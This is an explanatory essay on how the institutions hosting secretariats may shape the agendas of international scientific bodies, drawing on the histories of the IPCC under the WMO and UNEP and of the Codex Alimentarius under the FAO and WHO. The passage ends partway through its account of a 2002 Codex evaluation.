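# How the host institution of a secretariat shapes an international scientific body's agenda

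## What the host of a secretariat does, and how its influence could be shown

International scientific bodies gather experts to judge what existing research has established and report the result to governments, usually as a scientific assessment. The best-known body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Others deal with biodiversity, radiation, food standards and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Most of these bodies have no legal or administrative structure of their own, so they cannot hire staff or sign a lease. An existing organisation, called the host institution, does this for them. It employs the secretariat, the permanent staff who organise the body's meetings, documents, budget and experts, and applies its administrative rules to those staff.

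The host of a secretariat may do little more than provide offices and run the payroll. It may also shape the body's agenda, meaning which questions and risks the body takes up, in what order and in what terms. How much influence a host has matters when governments choose where to place a body. They have placed bodies concerned with AI with quite different hosts (the OECD, a national institute, the United Nations) and may set up more.

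### One assessment from request to publication

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), the biodiversity counterpart of the IPCC, is a convenient example because its written procedure is unusually detailed.

An IPBES assessment starts with a request from a government or other interested organisation. Requests go to the secretariat at least six months before a plenary, the meeting of member governments that takes the body's main decisions. In its guide to producing assessments, IPBES asks applicants to explain how urgent the matter is, which policies the assessment would serve, how much literature exists and what resources would be needed. The secretariat compiles the requests. A panel of 25 experts, five from each UN region, then ranks them in consultation with the bureau, the small elected group of officers who steer the body between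 plenaries. The plenary usually asks for a detailed scoping document before it commits to an assessment. A group of experts drafts the document, which covers the policy questions, geographic limits, chapter outlines, key datasets, possible partners and estimated cost. Governments go through it paragraph by paragraph and can approve the assessment, delay it, send it back for more scoping or reject it.

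The next step is to select authors. The expert panel calls for nominations, the secretariat keeps the lists, and the panel chooses. Under IPBES procedures, no more than a fifth of those chosen should be nominees of stakeholders rather than governments. If the pool is unbalanced, IPBES can seek extra nominations to fill the gaps. In one early year, IPBES counted nearly 1,700 nominees, of whom more than 500 were selected.

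The authors write a first draft, which outside experts review. Governments and experts then comment together on a second draft and a first version of the summary for policymakers. Finally, the plenary "accepts" the full report without debating its text and "approves" the summary line by line. The IPCC (2013) works by similar rules, with a scoping meeting, authors selected by the elected bureaux, two rounds of review and line-by-line approval of the summary. It also relies on technical support units, teams outside the central secretariat that help authors with their daily work. *Background document on institutional arrangements of existing science-policy interfaces* (2023), a compendium by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), lists the IPCC secretariat's own tasks. The secretariat organises meetings and prepares their documents, manages money and contracts, arranges travel for delegates who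 need support, keeps the archive and is the main point of contact for governments.

Formally, the secretariat decides almost nothing of substance. In its guidance on nominations to its expert panel, IPBES (2025) makes that panel, not the secretariat, responsible for selecting experts, guiding the scoping and reviewing drafts. Governments set the timetable, which a secretariat cannot do for them. In late 2025 they again failed to agree on a timeline for the current IPCC reports and settled for a measure that let work continue through 2026 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

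Secretariat staff have discretion in the work that precedes formal decisions. They group and word the requests before busy scientists read them, draft the decision that the plenary will amend, propose the budget, suggest whom to invite and tell the bureau what is feasible by when. Jörgens, Kolleck and Well (2024), in their *Introduction* to a volume on international environmental bureaucracies, report two findings about the secretariat of the UN biodiversity convention (a treaty body separate from IPBES). Governments usually amended or rewrote the staff's drafts on contested issues, but drafts on technical issues often passed with minor changes. Nearly all the tools that governments later used to manage overlaps with other treaties originated in a single document that the secretariat produced in 1995. Staff therefore seem to have the most discretion on technical questions. The same probably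 holds for assessments, though a paragraph-by-paragraph reading of the scoping document must limit that discretion somewhat.

### Host, parent, country, funder, member

Discussions of "who is behind" a scientific body often conflate five parties: the parent organisation, the host institution, the host country, the funders and the member states. The parent organisation founded the body or formally sponsors it, and may also be the host institution. The host country is the state where the secretariat is located. Funders usually pay into a trust fund, an account for voluntary contributions that the secretariat manages under the host institution's financial rules. Member states sit in the plenary. UNEP's compendium makes it possible to distinguish the five parties for the two largest assessment bodies. The figure for funders comes from *Reflections on the Role of International Public Administrations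 in the Anthropocene*, in which the political scientist Biermann (2024) looks back on two decades of this research.

| | IPCC | IPBES |
|---|---|---|
| Parent organisation | World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and UNEP | Founded by 94 governments, not by an organisation |
| Host institution | WMO | UNEP, at the plenary's request |
| Host country | Switzerland (Geneva) | Germany (Bonn) |
| Funders | Contributors to the IPCC trust fund | Contributors to a core trust fund; four countries supply 77 percent of the secretariat's income |
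| Member states | 195 | Any UN member state that chooses to join |

UNEP is a parent of the IPCC but not its host. It runs the secretariat of IPBES but is not a parent of that body, which is formally outside the United Nations. Germany is the host country of IPBES, a member and one of its four main funders, so evidence of German influence there would not show that UNEP has influence. The founders of IPBES saw the risk from money and wrote that contributions to the trust fund "will not orient the work", but they wrote no equally short statement about the risk from a host.

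A hosting agreement usually sets out what the host provides and what it may and may not decide. Such agreements try to separate two kinds of freedom. Programmatic independence is a body's freedom to choose and carry out its work without direction from its host. Administrative independence is its control over its own hiring, money and contracts. A hosted body can have a good deal of programmatic independence with hardly any administrative independence, and much of the argument about hosts is over whether a lack of administrative independence gradually reduces a body's freedom to choose its work.

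### Five channels of influence

A host can shape an agenda in several ways without giving orders about the science. The most basic is through hiring and reporting lines. The host writes the job description and sets the grade, and its managers appraise the staff they hire. The research that Biermann looks back on found a strong shipping background among the staff of the International Maritime Organization and a culture of traditional economics at the World Bank. If a health agency hosted a panel on AI and advertised for a director with public health experience, the panel might well devote a chapter to medical errors before it devoted one to cyberattacks.

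A host can also influence the agenda through money and financial rules, though more slowly. The WMO's financial regulations apply to the IPCC wherever the panel's own procedures don't cover a matter, and nearly any hosted body will have a similar arrangement in some form. For example, a host might take nine months to approve a contract for computer modelling, leading a report's authors to drop the question that needed it.

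The IPBES procedure shows how a host could influence the agenda through control of documents, meetings and expert lists. For example, secretariat staff could list three requests about catastrophic accidents under "other matters", and the experts might not reach them until six in the evening.

The host's mission can influence the agenda partly because the ministries that deal with the host may also send the delegates. Delegates from an environment ministry and a finance ministry bring different questions to the same subject. If a trade organisation hosted the panel on AI, trade ministries might send the delegates, and market access would come up first. This influence is limited because governments can send whom they like. Each IPCC member, for instance, designates its own focal point for IPCC business.

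The last channel is pressure to serve the host's own programme. The host has projects and donors to look after, and may be tempted to use the respected scientific panel whose secretariat it houses. For example, an agency about to launch a training scheme for regulators could ask the panel's staff to bring forward a report on training. This kind of pressure tends to leave evidence in letters and minutes. The effects of hiring may be larger, but they are much harder to study because they leave almost no trace.

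### What theories of secretariat power predict

Political scientists have explained the power of international staff in two main ways, one of which comes from economics. In *Delegation under anarchy*, Hawkins, Lake and colleagues (2006) treat states as principals and international organisations as their agents. They define delegation as a conditional grant of authority that the principal can revoke. An agent can abuse this authority by shirking (making less effort than it should) or by slippage (shifting policy from the principal's preferences towards its own). States defend themselves by screening, monitoring and punishing agents. An agent's autonomy is the room for manoeuvre that remains after these controls, while its discretion is the leeway that states grant on purpose. In Hawkins and colleagues' example, UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion because they could choose which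 sites to visit, but constant pressure from the United States and other members of the Security Council left them little autonomy.

On this theory, a secretariat should gain influence when states disagree or pay little attention, and lose it when a few powerful states care a great deal. Jörgens and colleagues add that staff have more freedom when states also deal with them individually, because staff can then side with some states against others. Hawkins and colleagues use "principal" only for an actor that can both grant authority and take it back. The plenary has this power over the secretariat's work and the host has it over staff jobs, so a hosted secretariat plausibly answers to two principals. If this extension is right, the host's wishes should be visible mainly where the plenary is divided or paying little attention.

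Barnett and Finnemore (1999), in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, object that this approach requires knowing beforehand what the agent wants, which is hard to know about an organisation whose mission the states themselves wrote. Drawing on the sociologist Max Weber, they argue that bureaucracies have authority because people regard impersonal rules as legitimate and because staff hold expertise and information that others lack. Bureaucracies use that authority to classify things, fix the meaning of words and spread norms. The UN refugee agency's working definition of "refugee", for example, strongly affects who counts as one. The World Bank has criteria that separate peasants from farmers and day labourers, and its staff credit only some of these groups with knowledge relevant to development.

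If Barnett and Finnemore are right, a host can have influence even when governments agree and nobody intends it. This influence would appear in vocabulary and categories more than in votes, and it would survive close supervision because it looks technical. A body that moved to a new host should gradually adopt the new host's terminology as staff turn over. The principal-agent account gives no particular reason to expect this if the same governments supervise the body just as closely after the move.

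In *Managers of Global Change*, Biermann and Siebenhüner (2009) studied individual secretariats, mostly environmental ones. They distinguished cognitive influence (on what people know and believe), normative influence (on how negotiations run and what rules they produce) and executive influence (on what countries manage to carry out). Cognitive influence matters most for a body that produces assessments. They also found that a secretariat's influence depended heavily on the leadership and attitudes of its staff, so two secretariats with similar mandates can behave quite differently. This makes it harder to attribute influence to the host, because a forceful director's effect can be mistaken for the host's.

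The later history of one of their cases suggests that a secretariat's influence depends on states. In 2009 a study in the same project described the secretariat of the UN climate convention (again a treaty body, not the IPCC) as being in a "straitjacket" imposed by governments. Later researchers found that it had escaped these constraints after the failed Copenhagen summit of that year, with the permission, Biermann says, of governments that had lost collective leadership. The secretariat had not changed hosts in the meantime. Bauer and colleagues (2024) note in *Means of bureaucratic influence* that there is still lively debate about how far, and under what conditions, international staff shape policy.

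This research is also limited because it mostly examines whether secretariats influence governments. Even good evidence that a secretariat shapes the agenda is not enough to show that its host does. That would also require evidence that the host shapes the secretariat.

### Why a match proves little, and what would prove more

Comparing hosts with agendas is the natural test of influence, but it runs into a selection problem because governments' view of a subject can explain both. Governments that think of a subject as environmental will tend to give the new body an environmental mandate and also to place it in an environment agency. A panel inside an environment agency might therefore write about ecosystems, and one inside an economic organisation about growth, even if the hosts did nothing except pay salaries. Hawkins and colleagues build on research that treats states as forward-looking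 designers of institutions, and such designers would be unlikely to pick a host at random. The same problem applies to staff. Jörgens and colleagues point out that people who apply for jobs in a field already care about it more than the average citizen does, so staff who share their employer's views may have held them before they were hired.

The problem can also hide a host's influence. Johnson and Urpelainen (2012), in *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations*, argue that staff of existing organisations regularly help states design new ones, and gain discretion in doing so even when they openly oppose what the states want. Other organisations created most of the international organisations formed in the past five decades. A future host may therefore write part of a body's mandate before the body exists. Attributing the resulting match only to the founders'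 wishes would then understate the host's influence.

Better evidence would come from cases where the host changes while other things stay the same, or where the host and the body want different things. A change of host comes closest to an experiment, because the subject and most of the members stay the same while the secretariat's employer changes. If different risks, terms or professions appear only after the move, the new host is a strong candidate for the cause. If nothing changes over several years, that supports the view that the host is only a landlord. But governments usually have a reason for moving a secretariat, and if they moved it because they wanted a new agenda, that agenda would probably have come anyway. A shift that began before the move is evidence against the new host as its cause.

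Two bodies that work on the same subject under different hosts allow a comparison at a single point in time. Internet regulation offers a close example. According to research that Jörgens and colleagues cite, the secretariat of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, developed the idea of "internet universality", the Council of Europe's secretariat secured more emphasis on human rights and stakeholder participation, and the OECD's secretariat moved the discussion towards data protection. Each emphasis is roughly what the organisation's name would suggest. This is only suggestive evidence, because the three organisations have different members and mandates, and the secretariats were their own, not those of bodies they hosted. Two bodies that shared most of their members would provide much stronger evidence.

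The remaining kind of evidence is a documented dispute in which the host and the body wanted different things and the record shows who prevailed. When the two agree, it is impossible to tell from the agreement which of them had the power. The UN desertification convention provides a related case. Its secretariat was pivotal in setting up a permanent committee to review how countries carried out the treaty, although most donor countries did not want one. The staff prevailed over the countries that funded them, which is hard to explain as mere service. A dispute with a host would be informative in the same way, whether it concerned a chapter or only a job title. But staff who anticipate what their employer would like, and act accordingly, never cause a dispute. Secretariats also publish no position papers and, as Jörgens and colleagues observe, often present their preferences as somebody else's.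 The absence of a recorded dispute is therefore weak evidence that the host did not influence the agenda.

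## The climate panel under the meteorological and environment agencies

The IPCC's secretariat has always worked from the WMO's headquarters in Geneva, so the panel's history cannot show how a change of host affects its agenda. But the panel's mandate changed greatly under that host, and the panel and its two parent organizations disputed in writing who controls the secretariat.

### Why the panel has two parents

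In the first half of the 1980s, the WMO, UNEP and the International Council of Scientific Unions, a non-governmental federation, held a series of climate workshops in Villach, Austria. At the 1985 workshop, scientists attending in a personal capacity agreed that global mean temperature would rise more in the first half of the twenty-first century than ever before in human history. They suggested that the three organisations set up a small task force that could, if necessary, begin considering a global convention.

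*Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) traces what happened next through documents and interviews with several of the people involved. Agrawala had worked for one of the panel's working groups in 1994–95. The three organisations quickly formed the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, in July 1986, with two members from each sponsor. One member, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, recalled that the group had "no money and no muscle". It did not have to report to governments, or even to its sponsors' governing bodies. An observer compared its members to private consultants for the heads of the three organisations.

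UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, had just seen governments sign the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and wanted a similar treaty on climate. He wrote to the US secretary of state, George Shultz, urging action, and a board of US agencies took up the letter in 1986.

The agencies disagreed. The Department of Energy objected to basing a convention on the Villach report because government officials had not prepared it. Agrawala suspects some rivalry, since the department was running its own assessment and competing for the same scientists. The White House thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive measures. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department liked the idea of a convention but wanted governments involved in settling the disputed science first. They compromised by proposing an "intergovernmental mechanism" for assessing the science. This gave the Department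 of Energy an assessment by official experts, the White House a delay, and the agencies that favoured a convention a process that might lead to one. Skodvin, in *Origin and Design*, adds that the United States probably wanted more control over any discussion of government action, for which no other political forum existed in 1988.

The WMO's congress adopted a resolution along these lines in May 1987. About a week later the WMO's executive council asked its secretary-general to set up the mechanism with UNEP's director, and UNEP's governing body soon agreed. The decision came a year before the Toronto climate conference of June 1988 and that year's hot summer, which some accounts credit with prompting the panel's creation.

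The United States wanted both organisations involved because the WMO was the natural sponsor for an assessment of climate science but lacked expertise on policy responses, which UNEP could supply. US officials were also wary of Tolba, who had alienated some of their allies during the ozone talks, and did not want him to control the climate work as tightly. The WMO reportedly also wanted to limit his control. The International Council of Scientific Unions dropped out, partly because it was more interested in research than in policy and perhaps also because a non-governmental body was a poor fit for an intergovernmental panel.

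The selection problem is unusually clear here because the most influential government chose the sponsors partly for the effect it expected them to have, and joint sponsorship was a way of limiting one of them. If the early panel was cautious about policy, the cause could be the WMO, or a government that wanted the WMO involved because it wanted caution. Agrawala suggests that rivalry among the sponsors also protected the science, because none of them could control the panel and they had to accept open procedures and an independent scientist, Bolin, as chair. On this view, a panel with a single sponsor might have had much less credibility.

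### What each parent brought

The WMO brought its member governments and its way of holding meetings. In March 1988 its secretary-general wrote to ask those governments whether they wanted to be represented on the new panel, which he hoped would stay small enough to work effectively. Hughes reports in *Analysing the IPCC as Actors, Activities and Forms of Authority* that 30 countries sent delegates to the first plenary that November. Eight countries supplied 61 percent of the 90 government representatives: 15 came from the United States, 11 from Japan, eight from Canada, five from the Soviet Union, and four each from Australia, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The panel soon gave up the idea of a small core membership so that more developing countries could take part. According to Agrawala, the number of participating countries from outside the OECD rose from 14 at the first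 plenary to 48 in 1990 and 98 in 1995.

At first the panel essentially followed the WMO's general regulations and meeting procedures. The chairs of two of its three working groups, John Houghton of the United Kingdom and Yuri Izrael of the Soviet Union, were WMO veterans. Governments had settled these posts beforehand. The panel's working habits came from a few countries at least as much as from the WMO. Hughes reports that the panel adopted peer review because the United States insisted on it, and that Australia's delegates pressed for objectivity and for involving subject experts.

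N. Sundararaman, a scientist on loan to the WMO from the US Federal Aviation Administration, had a direct hand in the panel's mandate, helping to draft the executive council's 1987 resolution. He became the panel's first secretary in May 1988, wrote the background papers for its first plenary and held the post until 2002. Sundararaman fits Johnson and Urpelainen's account of staff who help to design new organisations, but he used his influence to broaden the agenda. He had begun his career on a wide-ranging US climate assessment in the early 1970s and thought the new panel should cover impacts as well as physical science, whereas a weather agency guarding its own specialism would be expected to prefer a narrower scope. He also made the case to former colleagues in US agencies, so it is hard to say how much of his influence came from his position at the WMO and how much from his ties to the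 US government.

The WMO's 1987 resolution asked for assessments of the magnitude, timing and potential impact of climate change, but did not mention what governments might do about it. UNEP and the WMO included response options in the joint terms of reference they drew up in the summer of 1988, and Malta pushed for them at the UN General Assembly that autumn. This change may partly reflect the difference between a weather agency and an environment agency, but US officials had also strongly influenced the 1987 resolution, and some of them did not want to discuss policy.

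UNEP's effect on the structure is easier to document. Delegates arrived at the first plenary unsure whether to have three working groups or five. In his opening speech, UNEP's director, Tolba, suggested three, for science, impacts and policy responses, and most delegations agreed. The panel has kept three groups through all six completed assessment rounds, though what they cover has changed somewhat. UNEP therefore shaped the agenda considerably without housing the secretariat, because it had a forceful director when governments were deciding.

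The WMO's mission could also have influenced the agenda through the offices governments used to deal with the panel. At first, most governments coordinated their participation through the weather service or a related department. Agrawala found that in many developing countries, these offices did a poor job of passing the panel's reports and requests to the ministries for energy, transport or the environment. This could limit who nominated authors, and therefore which experts were available.

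The panel's link to national weather services has weakened. Hughes counts 59 of 185 national contact points, or 32 percent, in meteorological departments. Many governments moved the role to environment departments as climate change became more important politically. Almost all of the most active governments have placed it outside the weather service. Ten countries made 276 of the 433 interventions from the floor at the October 2010 plenary, and only Sweden among them now has its contact point in its weather service. The United States uses its State Department, Germany its foreign office and Saudi Arabia its petroleum ministry. The WMO was the host throughout, so its ties to weather services may have affected the early delegations but were not strong enough to keep the contact points there.

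### Governments move the negotiations

Within two years of its first plenary, the panel lost a large part of its agenda, though neither parent agency wanted this. In the first assessment, a US State Department official chaired the third working group, which dealt with "response strategies". Its remit included legal instruments and possible elements of a climate convention, which the General Assembly had asked for in December 1988. Most of its authors were junior policymakers and negotiators. Skodvin thinks this may have helped the scientists. Governments had nowhere else to hold preliminary negotiations, so the third group acted as a "buffer" that kept some of the politics away from the other two.

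In October 1989 the WMO and UNEP set up a small task force on a convention, with two members from each organisation, three experts from the panel's legal subgroup and the coordinator of a forthcoming climate conference. Tolba hoped that a low-key technical group could prepare a treaty without the General Assembly, as a similar group had done for ozone.

Some large developing countries, especially Brazil and Mexico, were suspicious of both the task force and the panel. Few developing countries had taken part in the panel's first assessment. Brazil and Mexico also thought climate change was not a purely technical matter, because it was inseparable from economic development. They pressed the General Assembly to take charge, and the United States eventually supported them. In 1990 the assembly set up the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee, which first met in February 1991 and produced the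 UN climate convention in time for governments to sign it in June 1992.

The panel now had to find other work for its third group, and its leaders gave the group "cross-cutting economic issues". Bolin wanted its authors to be of "comparable stature" to the physical scientists in the first group. Economists became central to the group's work, which soon led to a dispute over a chapter in the second assessment that valued a human life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in developing ones. In July 1995 the plenary refused to approve the group's report, and governments had to hold another session.

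This was probably the largest change ever made to the panel's agenda, and the secretariat's employer stayed the same throughout. Governments took the policy negotiations away from the panel, and the panel's leaders brought in the economists. The host's mission does not help explain either step. The WMO had no particular interest in putting economics at the centre of a working group, and it had tried, together with UNEP, to keep the negotiations out of the General Assembly.

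The negotiators' committee then asked the panel for work on the relative warming effects of different gases, the state of knowledge for assessing impacts, and emissions scenarios. It wanted the results before a conference in March 1995, but the panel's next full report was not due until later that year. In a speech in 1994, the committee's chairman, Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, accused the panel of a "Dr. Frankenstein Syndrome", saying it had nourished the idea of a convention and was now telling the convention that it had its own programme of work. The panel delivered a special report on all three subjects in time, and later added short technical papers that took about six months each. Officers of the committee and the panel had been meeting regularly since November 1993. Agrawala describes these exchanges in detail without mentioning any role for the WMO's management, and finds that both parent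 agencies played "increasingly marginal roles" in the panel's design after 1988.

### Who works on the reports each day

Hughes divides the IPCC into five units: the panel of member governments, the bureau, the secretariat, the technical support units and the authors. Only about half of the member governments regularly send anyone to plenaries. The bureau has 34 elected members, mostly scientists with other jobs. The IPCC does not pay authors, who mainly work for universities, research institutes and government agencies. The only dedicated staff are the 13 to 15 people in the Geneva secretariat and the five to 15 in each working group's technical support unit.

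The support units have more daily contact with an assessment than anyone else. They draw up the timetable, administer the selection of authors, organise the review and edit the chapters. Scientists usually lead the units, and they have often already served as authors, bureau members or national delegates. At the beginning of a cycle, the secretariat helps the chair and the panel plan the work and introduces new bureau members to the procedures. It is less directly involved once the units are running.

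National governments pay for the units. For each working group the panel elects one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. In practice the developed country funds the unit and usually houses it in its co-chair's own institution, which might be a university, a weather service or an environment agency. Hughes lists the countries that have hosted them:

| Assessment | Physical science | Impacts | Responses and mitigation |
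|---|---|---|---|
| First | United Kingdom | Soviet Union, Australia | United States |
| Second | United Kingdom | United States | Canada |
| Third | United Kingdom | United States | Netherlands |
| Fourth | United States | United Kingdom | Netherlands |
| Fifth | Switzerland | United States | Germany |
| Sixth | France | Germany | United Kingdom |

The United Kingdom and the United States account for ten of the 18 places. The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies, reviewed the panel in 2010. Its report, *Climate change assessments*, noted that the co-chair whose country houses the unit generally has "a particularly strong voice" in the working group. It also found that the cost restricts who can be nominated, because a developed country that nominates a co-chair must be willing to fund a unit. Hughes found that the units consult the co-chair from the developing country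 but work mainly for the one from the host country.

This bears on the suspicion that the host, an organisation of weather services, must have tilted the panel towards physical science. Several facts are consistent with that suspicion. The first working group's conclusions have been the most influential, and climate models have historically had the highest standing of any method. Some people in and around the panel thought that the third group did not do real science. At the first plenary, Zimbabwe and some other delegations wanted climate change treated as a development issue, but the more technical framing prevailed.

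It is hard to see how the WMO could have caused this tilt. It would have to arise in the outline of a report, the choice of authors or the editing of drafts. The bureau and the support units do most of that work and governments approve the outline, while the WMO's employees organise meetings and travel. In comments that the IPCC (2012) circulated at a plenary, its parent organisations, UNEP and the WMO, wrote that the support units belong to arrangements made by member governments and have no institutional link with either organisation.

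Differences between the disciplines offer a simpler explanation. When the panel began, physical climate scientists were already well organised, could easily identify the experts in their field and agreed on how to review each other's work. This was much less true of researchers who studied impacts. The difference was still visible in the third assessment, where journal articles made up 84 percent of the physical science group's references and 59 percent of the impacts group's, and the impacts group drew on three times as many journals. Research funding also supports this explanation, since the United States and the United Kingdom had led the international climate research agenda, while scientists in India, for example, were concentrating on local pollution.

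Hughes's finding concerns who has contact with the assessment, so it doesn't rule out influence from the WMO. Staff in Geneva could still affect the assessment early on, when they help plan the work. Meteorologists can also influence the reports through member states. Some support units have been in national weather services, and China, which has co-chaired the first group since the third assessment, built up its own support staff inside the China Meteorological Administration. But this influence would come from the WMO's members, and it would probably exist wherever the secretariat was. The WMO's own contribution to any tilt seems to have been small after the first few years.

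### Who controls the secretariat

The memorandum that UNEP and the WMO signed in 1989 made the secretariat responsible for coordinating the production of reports. The support units, which the memorandum did not provide for, developed informally and took over much of this work.

When the panel reviewed the secretariat's staffing in 2008–09, the secretary, Renate Christ, asked for two more science officers. She also proposed that the secretariat help with themes that cut across the three working groups and with checking the reports' use of literature from outside academic journals. A task group of the panel refused, replying that the support units provided the scientific expertise and that the secretariat should be concerned with the quality and efficiency of processes "rather than with their substance". According to Hughes, the proposal had also brought Christ into conflict with the support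 units' staff. Christ had previously worked for UNEP, so her proposal is poor evidence of a meteorological agenda. The refusal does show that the panel was prepared to keep staff employed by its host away from the science.

The InterAcademy Council reviewed the IPCC soon afterwards, when errors in the fourth assessment, notably about Himalayan glaciers, had damaged the panel's reputation. The reviewers found that the IPCC was legally a joint subsidiary of the WMO and UNEP but had "operated in practice as an independent organization". The two parent organisations appeared to exercise only "modest oversight". The reviewers based this mainly on what the heads of the two organisations had told them, and said the relationship needed further investigation.

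The reviewers were more critical of the practical arrangements. The secretariat then had ten people, who reported to the panel's chair on technical and most administrative matters and to UNEP and the WMO on personnel. Most were WMO employees under WMO rules, the deputy secretary followed UN staff regulations, and the secretary had to comply with both. The reviewers judged that the secretariat could no longer do its job properly, partly because being inside a UN specialised agency limited its staffing and budget. They recommended that the plenary elect an executive director, a senior scientist equal in standing to the working group co-chairs, who would serve for only one assessment.

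An elected head would have owed the job to the plenary rather than the WMO. Governments showed little interest in the idea. A task group of 27 countries, whose proposals the IPCC (2011) circulated that April, consulted the WMO among others. The WMO's representative said that the heads of such secretariats normally had two-year renewable contracts, and that in the UN system the title "executive director" usually belonged to the head of a programme. The task group proposed that the post remain appointed and that its holder continue to "report formally to WMO as employer", with the WMO consulting the panel's officers on appraisals and contract renewals. At the plenary in Abu Dhabi in May 2011, governments created an executive committee to act between plenaries, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–13 May 2011* (2011) records, but did not create the post of executive director.

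A year later, the panel openly disagreed with the WMO and UNEP over whom the secretariat answered to. The panel had drafted new terms of reference under which the secretariat would be "accountable to the Panel", and to the WMO and UNEP only for managing resources. The two organisations replied on 7 June 2012, during the Geneva plenary that was due to discuss the draft. They wrote that neither the panel nor its members had the authority to amend the terms, which only the WMO and UNEP could change by mutual consent. The secretary answered to the heads of the two organisations. They complained that the draft read as if the IPCC were independent of them, like a treaty body, and as if they merely provided administrative services.

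The plenary conceded, and the IPCC (2012) decision from the same session lists the secretariat's "functions", presents them as carrying out the 1989 memorandum and does not mention whom the secretariat is accountable to. The panel's chair could still give views on hiring and appraising the secretary and the deputy, but through WMO and UNEP procedures. An IPCC (2012) press release later that month called this "further clarification". The WMO's rules also affected the panel's own. A document the IPCC (2012) prepared for the session included last proposals from the WMO's legal counsel to make an appendix to the panel's procedures fully consistent with WMO rules.

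The WMO and UNEP won this dispute on accountability and employment, so the panel's administrative independence remained limited. No chapter, risk or choice of author was at stake. The two agencies could keep the secretariat without fighting over the science, because the panel had by then placed most of the scientific work elsewhere. The support units probably protect the panel from its host better than any clause in the memorandum. But the countries that pay for the units, which have always been developed countries, gain influence instead.

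The arrangement was much the same in March 2026, with the secretariat still at the WMO. The IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026) describe mainly logistical work. In about five months, the staff had arranged travel support for 454 people attending expert and author meetings, maintained the system through which governments nominate authors, and run a review that drew more than 30,000 comments on a draft report on cities. The secretariat holds lists and drafts in its online systems, which could in principle give it influence, but the working groups still choose the authors and answer the comments.

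The WMO's rules affected the pace of some of this work. The panel had asked for a plan for the secretariat's future staffing, and the secretariat invited bids from consultants in May 2025. After a selection under its own regulations, the WMO awarded the six-month contract in January 2026. The panel was due to consider the plan at its session in the second half of 2026. Governments were also carrying out a regular review of the IPCC (2026) principles and procedures. The panel can amend these itself, but it cannot change the 1989 memorandum without UNEP and the WMO.

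## Food standards between the agriculture and health agencies

The Codex Alimentarius Commission sets international food standards. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO) founded it in 1963, and its secretariat works at the FAO's headquarters in Rome. Unlike the IPCC, Codex adopts rules, which it bases on scientific assessments. It is a useful case because its founders have different missions. The FAO deals mainly with agriculture ministries and the WHO with health ministries. If hosts shape agendas, Codex should have somewhat favoured trade in farm products over consumers' health, and some of its critics have long suspected that it did.

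### How Codex divides its work

Codex standards limit pesticide residues, additives and contaminants in food. They also define products, so that a tin labelled "sardines" holds what the buyer expects. Countries can ignore the standards, but since 1994 doing so has sometimes had legal consequences. Codex has two official purposes, "protecting the health of consumers and ensuring fair practices in food trade", and its statutes do not rank them.

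A standard normally goes through eight steps. The commission, which is the Codex plenary, decides to start work and picks a committee. The secretariat or the committee arranges a first draft, members comment on it, the committee revises it, and the commission or its executive committee adopts it provisionally. After a second round of comments and revision, the commission adopts the final text, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a simple majority.

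The secretariat is a small part of this system. *Report of the Evaluation of the Codex Alimentarius* (Traill, Bedouin and colleagues, 2002) gives the division of labour and costs in 2002. The costs are for a biennium, the two-year budget period of the FAO and WHO.

| Function | Who does it | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | Six professional and seven support staff in the FAO's Food and Nutrition Division | Core budget of about $5 million: 80 percent FAO, 20 percent WHO |
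| Drafting of standards | Committees of governments, each with a host country that nominates the chair | Host countries: about $3.5 million, plus roughly as much in staff time |
| Scientific advice | Expert committees that the FAO and WHO run jointly | About $1.9 million in direct costs: 45 percent FAO, 55 percent WHO |

The expert committees are outside Codex. The Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) began work in 1956 and now also covers contaminants and residues of veterinary drugs. The Joint Meeting on Pesticide Residues has met since 1963. Its finding on the weedkiller glyphosate later conflicted with that of the WHO's cancer agency. Each expert body has one secretary in the FAO and another in the WHO, and the two agencies share the choice of experts. Although the FAO employs the people who run Codex, it chooses only the residue specialists for pesticides, and the WHO chooses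 the toxicologists.

Experts carry out what Codex calls risk assessment. They identify a hazard, work out what dose does harm, estimate how much of the substance people eat, and combine these findings into an estimate of the risk. Governments are responsible for risk management, in which they weigh the possible rules using the assessment and other factors relevant to health or fair trade, then choose one. The separation is meant to stop governments from bending the science to fit the rule they want.

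In practice, the two parts often overlapped. Traill and colleagues found that delegates reopened scientific questions in the committees, using "quasi-scientific arguments" for positions they held on other grounds. Their example is aflatoxin M1, a toxin that passes into milk from mouldy animal feed. A committee began work on a limit in 1990. It first favoured 0.05 micrograms per kilogram, while several countries said that ten times as much would be safe. The committee argued for a decade before asking JECFA to compare the two limits. JECFA found a negligible difference in liver cancer risk. In 2001 the commission adopted the higher limit, despite the reservations of the European Union and Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups. Traill and colleagues blame much of the delay on the committee's failure to ask the experts a clear question.

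Governments decide what the rules should be, but the parent agencies, FAO and WHO, have a direct say in what the experts study. Around 15 percent of JECFA's work in 2002 addressed the agencies' own priorities rather than requests from Codex. Codex had no budget of its own for scientific advice. When it asked for advice on subjects outside the standing committees' remit, it often got none, which the agencies' scientific officers attributed mostly to lack of money. More than 20 requests were outstanding by June 2003, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Report of the Fifty-Second Session of the Executive Committee* (2003).

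### The 2002 evaluation

The heads of the FAO and WHO commissioned the evaluation, and Codex had also asked for a review. The team had five members, three of them from outside the two organisations, and an independent panel of ten experts advised it. Team members visited 24 countries and the European Commission. They sent a questionnaire to 186 governments, of which 103 replied, and another to observer organisations, which drew 40 replies. The questions about expert advice often went unanswered, apparently because many governments did not understand how the expert committees worked. The findings on the secretariat and on priorities are therefore more reliable than those on expert advice.

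The evaluators wanted Codex to put consumers' health first. They proposed that it give priority to standards affecting health and safety, then to standards for particular foods that developing countries needed, then to those that developed countries needed, and last to labelling unrelated to health. They also suggested a new mandate that mentioned protecting consumers' health but not fair practices in trade.

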